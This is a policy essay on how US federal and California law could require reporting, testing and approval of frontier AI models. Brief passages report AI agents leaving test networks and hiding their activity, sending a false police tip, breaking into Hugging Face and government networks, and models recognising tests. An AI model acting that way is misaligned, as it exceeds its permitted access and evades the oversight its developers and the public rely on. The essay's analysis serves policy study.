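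So a precursor law should cover failures that share a cause with the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. An agent that leaves its test network and hides what it is doing is a plausible precursor to a worse loss of control. The Irreplaceable Education Fund says an AI agent sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, but it is harder to see what catastrophe that could lead to. We also learn little from any of these incidents about whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen.

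### How wide should the law be?

A broad definition could also burden ordinary uses of AI. An agent that emails the wrong customer has done something its user didn't want. If companies had to report every such mistake, officials might miss the important ones. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

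Arnold and Llerena suggest several ways to limit the burden of reporting. Companies could report most incidents periodically and in aggregate, without identifying details, and send only a short notice while they are still dealing with an emergency. An agency could narrow or widen the list of reportable events as it learned which ones were informative. The law would also need minimum requirements for risk assessments, since otherwise a company could avoid reporting problems by not looking for them.

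OpenAI's proposal for amending SB 53 defines serious incidents narrowly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the definition covers behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face attack but not misdirected emails, or the attack on OpenAI's own critical systems, where the victim was the developer. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection of developers' internal systems, but a law that covers precursors to catastrophe should also cover break-ins to those systems, since a model that takes them over could disable the controls meant to contain it.

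## Could governments approve or block AI models before the tests are settled?

The US government already reviews some frontier models before release, although Congress has passed no law requiring it. The Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI in June 2026, and officials then drew up a framework for evaluating models before public release. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described the framework as voluntary but added that nobody outside was sure companies could really refuse. By October, Conner (2026) was calling it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

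The administration had not published the framework by then. Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models from the same companies. Secrecy also makes it hard for a developer to argue that officials misapplied the framework or treated a competitor more leniently.

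According to AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), a summary of news reports, the administration went further on October 9 and ordered AI companies to report and fix security incidents. It acted after an Anthropic model entered government networks without authorization. A White House task force called the Superintelligence Force oversees the order, but the administration hasn't specified a penalty for ignoring it.

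The task force also has an agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. On December 3 the companies accepted deadlines for it, which IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news item based partly on reporting by Semafor, sets out:

- by December 31, 2026, set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors;
- by January 31, 2027, create independent committees to review whether the companies are keeping the agreement;
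- by the end of January, write standards for their internal controls.

The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards the auditors will use. They also haven't fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", so a company that misses the deadline breaks no law.

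### Four proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to give this a legal basis. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing by the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on November 19. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a fourth proposal. They had published no text as of September, when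 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised Reuters' reporting on the proposal.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Senate proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard | no binding federal standard | the regulator that grants approval | the government | Congress, as an open-ended duty of care |
| What the developer must show | that it follows its own published framework (July version) | enough to win approval | that the model meets the government's standards | that it designed the model with the goal of preventing catastrophes |
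| Who tests | independent verification organisations | independent verification organisations | government evaluators inside the company | still in dispute |
| What triggers a block | officials find the model dangerous | the developer has no approval | the Commerce Secretary finds the model unacceptably dangerous | officials judge the model unsafe |
| When officials could act | in an emergency (July version) | before each release | emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | not settled |
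| Stronger state laws | survive | survive | survive | overridden |

Suppose a model can guide a novice through part of making a nerve agent, but its developer thinks its filters will stop anyone from using it that way. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer could not release the model until it had persuaded the regulator, so doubt about the filters would count against the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could follow its own framework and release the model unless officials stepped in. The SAFE AI Act would let government staff try to get past the filters themselves. Under the Senate proposal, the question would be whether the developer had designed the model with enough care, as it would have been under the last version of SB 1047.

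The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. That version defines a frontier model much as the states do and counts later modifications towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post about the July bill, says any developer above that threshold would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. The post calls it a "visibility bill" backed by a strong emergency power. Trahan's Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised version.

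The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would cover models a company uses only internally, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face included at least one unreleased model. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

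They also identify its main weakness, the 18-month wait. Models became too capable for the UK institute's hardest hacking test in less time. Standards that take effect in 18 months will apply to models that nobody has tested yet. The Commerce Secretary would have an emergency power in the meantime, but only for what Jacobs called a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

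The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress that Democrats control, and would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### What Anthropic asked for

In 2024, Anthropic argued against most enforcement before harm, but it now supports a limited federal power to block models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the terms of a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress and that Politico obtained. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's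 control.

Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would look for such risks and report them within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

The word "imminent" is as unclear here as it was in Anthropic's 2024 letter. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. That is plausible, because a statute with a narrow trigger could replace an informal review with no fixed trigger.

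A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which goes further than the leaked draft. He opposes a general pause but proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. He would also have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

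An official can enforce the waiting period by comparing two dates in a company's records, without measuring danger, although someone has to define "much stronger". The power to block risky training is harder to apply because officials would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. That difficulty was one reason the "positive safety determination" in SB 1047 failed.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that large companies ask for regulation they can afford but their competitors can't.

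### What a developer could submit

To get a model approved, its developer has to submit something for officials to review. Maloy said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. In several industries, companies do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Britain adopted safety cases for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator must identify what could cause a major accident, explain how it controls each danger and get the regulator to accept this safety case before starting work. The regulator doesn't have to write detailed rules for every platform, which makes the approach attractive for AI, where nobody knows which detailed rules to write.

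Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments that an AI developer might make:

- the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe;
- the controls around the model would stop it from causing one;
- the model could cause one but can be trusted not to;
- AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the model to be safe.

The first argument is the simplest, but it gets harder to make as models improve. Suppose a developer can no longer make it about biological weapons, and relies on its safeguards. It wants to offer the model through its own website, and a regulator will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that the model causes an additional attack that kills more than 50 people. The developer's safety case might contain this calculation:

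| Step | Figure | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| People who seriously try to misuse the model each year | 10 | analysts' guess, informed by police records |
| Chance that each gets useful help despite the safeguards | 2% | experts tried 150 times and failed, so the upper bound is 3/150 |
| Chance that the help leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened | 1 in 2,000 | biologists' and analysts' guess |
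| Yearly chance of an additional attack | 1 in 10,000 | 10 × 0.02 × 0.0005 |

The model just meets the limit. But only the second figure comes from a test, and it assumes that terrorists are no better at defeating the safeguards than the hired experts. If 100 people try instead of 10, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,000. If one of the 10 finds wording that always defeats the safeguards and shares it with the other nine, the 2% becomes 100% and the chance rises to 1 in 200. Releasing the weights would have a similar effect, because users could remove the safeguards. The developer would need a new safety case, because the existing one covers only the use it describes.

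The regulator's limit of 1 in 10,000 is also a judgement, and no experiment could have supplied it.

The exercise is still useful because a reviewer can see which figures are guesses and which guess matters most. Based on the calculation, the developer could watch for people sharing successful wording and promise to suspend biology answers within an hour of finding any. An official could test the monitoring by planting such wording.

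A safety case can also merely confirm what people already believe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases invite this kind of confirmation bias, and that analysts should look for ways a system could be unsafe. An AI regulator could assign a second team to look for flaws in the developer's argument.

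### Who checks the developer's argument?

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators. Schiff wrote in September that putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies was one of the most promising suggestions (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

Supporters of private evaluators say these evaluators can adapt faster than officials. In *What They're Saying*, Rep. Lori Trahan's office collected comments on the July FRONTIER Act. In one, Andrew Freedman of the policy group Fathom argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He prefers a competitive market of verifiers, accountable for real-world outcomes, to fixed rules. But an evaluator whose mistakes show up only in catastrophes can keep a perfect record for years by luck, so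 accountability would have to depend on smaller failures.

Competition can also reward auditors for being lenient when companies choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Ordinarily each factory hired its auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

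AI regulators could copy all three changes. Anthropic's draft would stop a developer from paying for a favourable result, but a developer that can choose its evaluator can still avoid strict ones in future. The third change, rechecking the readings, would work for only some parts of an AI audit. A second team can repeat a hacking test or confirm that an alarm goes off, but it can't remeasure the number of terrorists assumed in the safety case.

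Public and private evaluators are both short of reliable tests, but government evaluators have an advantage in biology and nuclear weapons, where officials may know things they can't share with a private firm.

### Do the older approval systems transfer to AI?

People have proposed requiring approval for AI for years, pointing to industries that already require it. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, draws lessons from the FDA for general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, includes licensing among the powers a government might need. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that a model's safety depends on how people use it. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show the model whether the sender is marketing a product or stealing passwords, so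 nobody can certify the model alone as safe.

| | Reactors | Drugs | Aircraft | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure data | records of failed pumps and power cuts | patients' results in trials | records of failed parts and accidents | tests and losses of control, but no series of catastrophes |
| Stability of the design | decades | the same molecule | years, with approval for changes | often replaced within months |
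| Range of use | making power at one site | the conditions on the label, though doctors can go beyond it | stated limits on speed, height and weather | almost anything a user types |
| Whether the danger adapts | mostly not | mostly not, except for resistant germs | mostly not, since the calculations leave out sabotage | attackers do, and some models recognise tests |

Some of these differences weaken the comparison more than others. Developers partly choose how quickly they replace models, and a regulator could approve families of models and retest only what had changed. A chatbot's range of use is harder to limit, but a developer can restrict who gets access or block whole subjects. Adaptation is the hardest problem because attackers deliberately search for conditions that would defeat the safeguards, whereas a pump and its backup fail by accident. The closest precedent is in security,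 where nuclear plants have to stage mock attacks against their own guards.

Supporters can reply that older approval systems also began before anyone knew how to measure safety well. American officials began certifying aircraft in 1927, decades before British regulators worked out the limit of one failure in a billion hours. Congress required "adequate tests" of drugs in 1938, but the FDA didn't define a well-controlled trial until 1970. Congress required licences for commercial reactors in 1954, 21 years before the first large study of their accident risk.

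Early nuclear regulators compensated for their ignorance with distance. In 1950 a committee of the Atomic Energy Commission suggested keeping the public away from a reactor by a number of miles equal to:

*0.01 × √P*

where *P* is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A large modern reactor produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, so the formula would require about 17 miles. The committee didn't need to know how likely an accident was. It only needed to believe that a bigger reactor could do more harm and that distance would reduce it. Later regulators accepted strong containment buildings in place of some of the distance.

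An AI regulator could use crude safety margins in the same way. It could require stronger models to start with fewer users, or require hacking tests to run on computers with no internet connection. These limits would restrict some safe models too, just as the distance formula ruled out some safe sites.

The reply shows that a government can start regulating before its measures are mature. It gives less reason to expect them to mature, particularly for biological attacks, which may come with few warnings for regulators to learn from.

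### What American law allows

A federal agency that refused to approve a model would have to give reasons a court could review. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets judges overturn "arbitrary" or "capricious" agency decisions. In 1983 the Supreme Court used this test to rule against the Reagan administration, which had cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Officials had doubts about the seat belts, but they had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must look at the relevant evidence and explain how it leads to the decision.

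That doesn't require certainty. In another 1983 case, the Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume, for licensing purposes, that permanent storage of nuclear waste would release no radiation, even though nobody could prove it. The Court said judges should be "at their most deferential" when an agency makes scientific predictions at the edge of what experts know. An AI regulator could therefore block a model on incomplete evidence if it admitted the gaps and explained its choice, which would be hard to do if it refused to publish the framework it used.

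Since *Loper Bright* in 2024, courts decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to agencies, though Congress can still leave a choice to an agency by using words such as "reasonable". If Congress wants officials to decide how much risk is acceptable, it should make that clear in the law.

Congress must also give the agency some guidance, because in principle a law that gave officials unlimited discretion would unconstitutionally transfer legislative power to them. William Rehnquist, the fifth justice in the benzene majority, would have struck down part of the workplace safety law for this reason. But the Court hasn't overturned a federal statute on that ground since 1935. In 2001 it unanimously upheld the Clean Air Act's instruction to set air quality limits "requisite to protect the public health", saying that Congress doesn't have to specify how much of a harm is too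 much. An instruction to block models that pose an unreasonable risk of a defined catastrophe would probably be specific enough.

Giving the decision to a private evaluator would be riskier. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a federal telephone subsidy because the FCC kept control of the decisions. An evaluator could test a model and advise the Commerce Department, but a law that let the evaluator block a release on its own would likely be challenged in court.

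No statute clearly authorises the administration's present review. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. If the White House ordered a developer not to release a model, the developer could argue that the order also lacked authority from Congress. A developer that agreed to a voluntary review would find that argument harder to make, because the government had not ordered it to do anything.

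### Is releasing a model a form of speech?

The First Amendment makes it especially hard for the government to block publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. Maryland once required a licence to show films, and in 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that to ban a film, the censor had to go to court promptly and prove that the First Amendment didn't protect it. If the same rule applied to AI models, the government would have to prove quickly that a model was dangerous, and Congress couldn't put the burden of proof on developers as it does on drug companies.

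Courts have not settled whether the rule against prior restraint applies to AI models. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that requiring a licence to export encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its regulations. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

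The reasoning in the DVD case would help a regulator that blocks a model because it can break into networks. It would help less if the regulator objected that the model explains how to make a pathogen, because that harm comes from the words. Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download is also closer to ordinary publication than selling access to a service is.

Courts have occasionally accepted a prior restraint when the stakes were extreme. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He worried that wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear war. The government dropped the case after other writers published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order.

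### Wrongly blocked models

Even a lawful regulator would sometimes block a safe model. Suppose 10 of the next 200 frontier models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. It would flag 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones. If the regulator blocked every flagged model, about two-thirds of the blocked models would be safe, and developers would have good reason to call many of the refusals arbitrary.

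Blocking all 28 flagged models could still be right. If each block costs the public $1 billion in lost benefits, the total is $28 billion, and blocking is worthwhile if each of the 9 dangerous models would have caused more than about $3.1 billion in expected harm. For a $400 billion catastrophe, that means each dangerous model would have had a chance of more than about 1 in 130 of causing it. If officials instead held each flagged model for a month of further tests, at a cost of $100 million per model, and those tests caught the same 9 models, the holds would be worthwhile at a chance of about 1 in 1,300.

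Nobody knows whether the true chance is above or below those figures. But a short hold needs much less evidence than a permanent refusal, as the FDA's clinical holds suggest. A hold should have a deadline, a written explanation and an appeal, so officials can't use it to punish a company they dislike. The Senate proposal includes an appeal to a federal court.

### Who would control the rules?

Sacks's objection has some force, because approval doesn't cost less for a smaller company. If approval costs $50 million, a developer with $500 million in revenue spends 10% of its revenue on it, while one with $50 billion spends 0.1%. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting smaller developers, as the July FRONTIER Act did for its audits. But those developers could still build models that are just as dangerous, which was one of Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047.

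Large companies could also weaken the rules from within. Twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate about this on September 16, 2026 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They said AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" and asked for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent evaluations, and a federal minimum that states can exceed. They argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies disclose only what they choose to.

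The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports the letter's main point, because OpenAI wrote the framework and then offered the interpretation under which it had complied. With a government standard, the company would at least not control the wording. The standard could still be a poor one, though, and the letter doesn't specify how safe a model must be. Officials could already set binding requirements for things they know how to check, such as whether model weights are protected or test networks are isolated. They would have far less basis for choosing a pass mark for biology tests.

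Sacks and the letter's signatories worry about the same companies but draw opposite conclusions. A regulator with its own testers would be harder for a company to influence than one that depended on the company's data. The FAA, for example, had too few specialists of its own to challenge Boeing's assumptions about MCAS. But having its own testers would also make a regulator more expensive and give it more power to misuse.

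The letter's request for a federal minimum matters most in the Senate, where the negotiators' proposal would override state AI laws. If Congress passed a general duty of care and overrode SB 53, California could no longer enforce the promises in a developer's framework, and federal officials might need years to work out what the new duty required. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supported the July FRONTIER Act, asked Trahan to prevent this gap by keeping state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.
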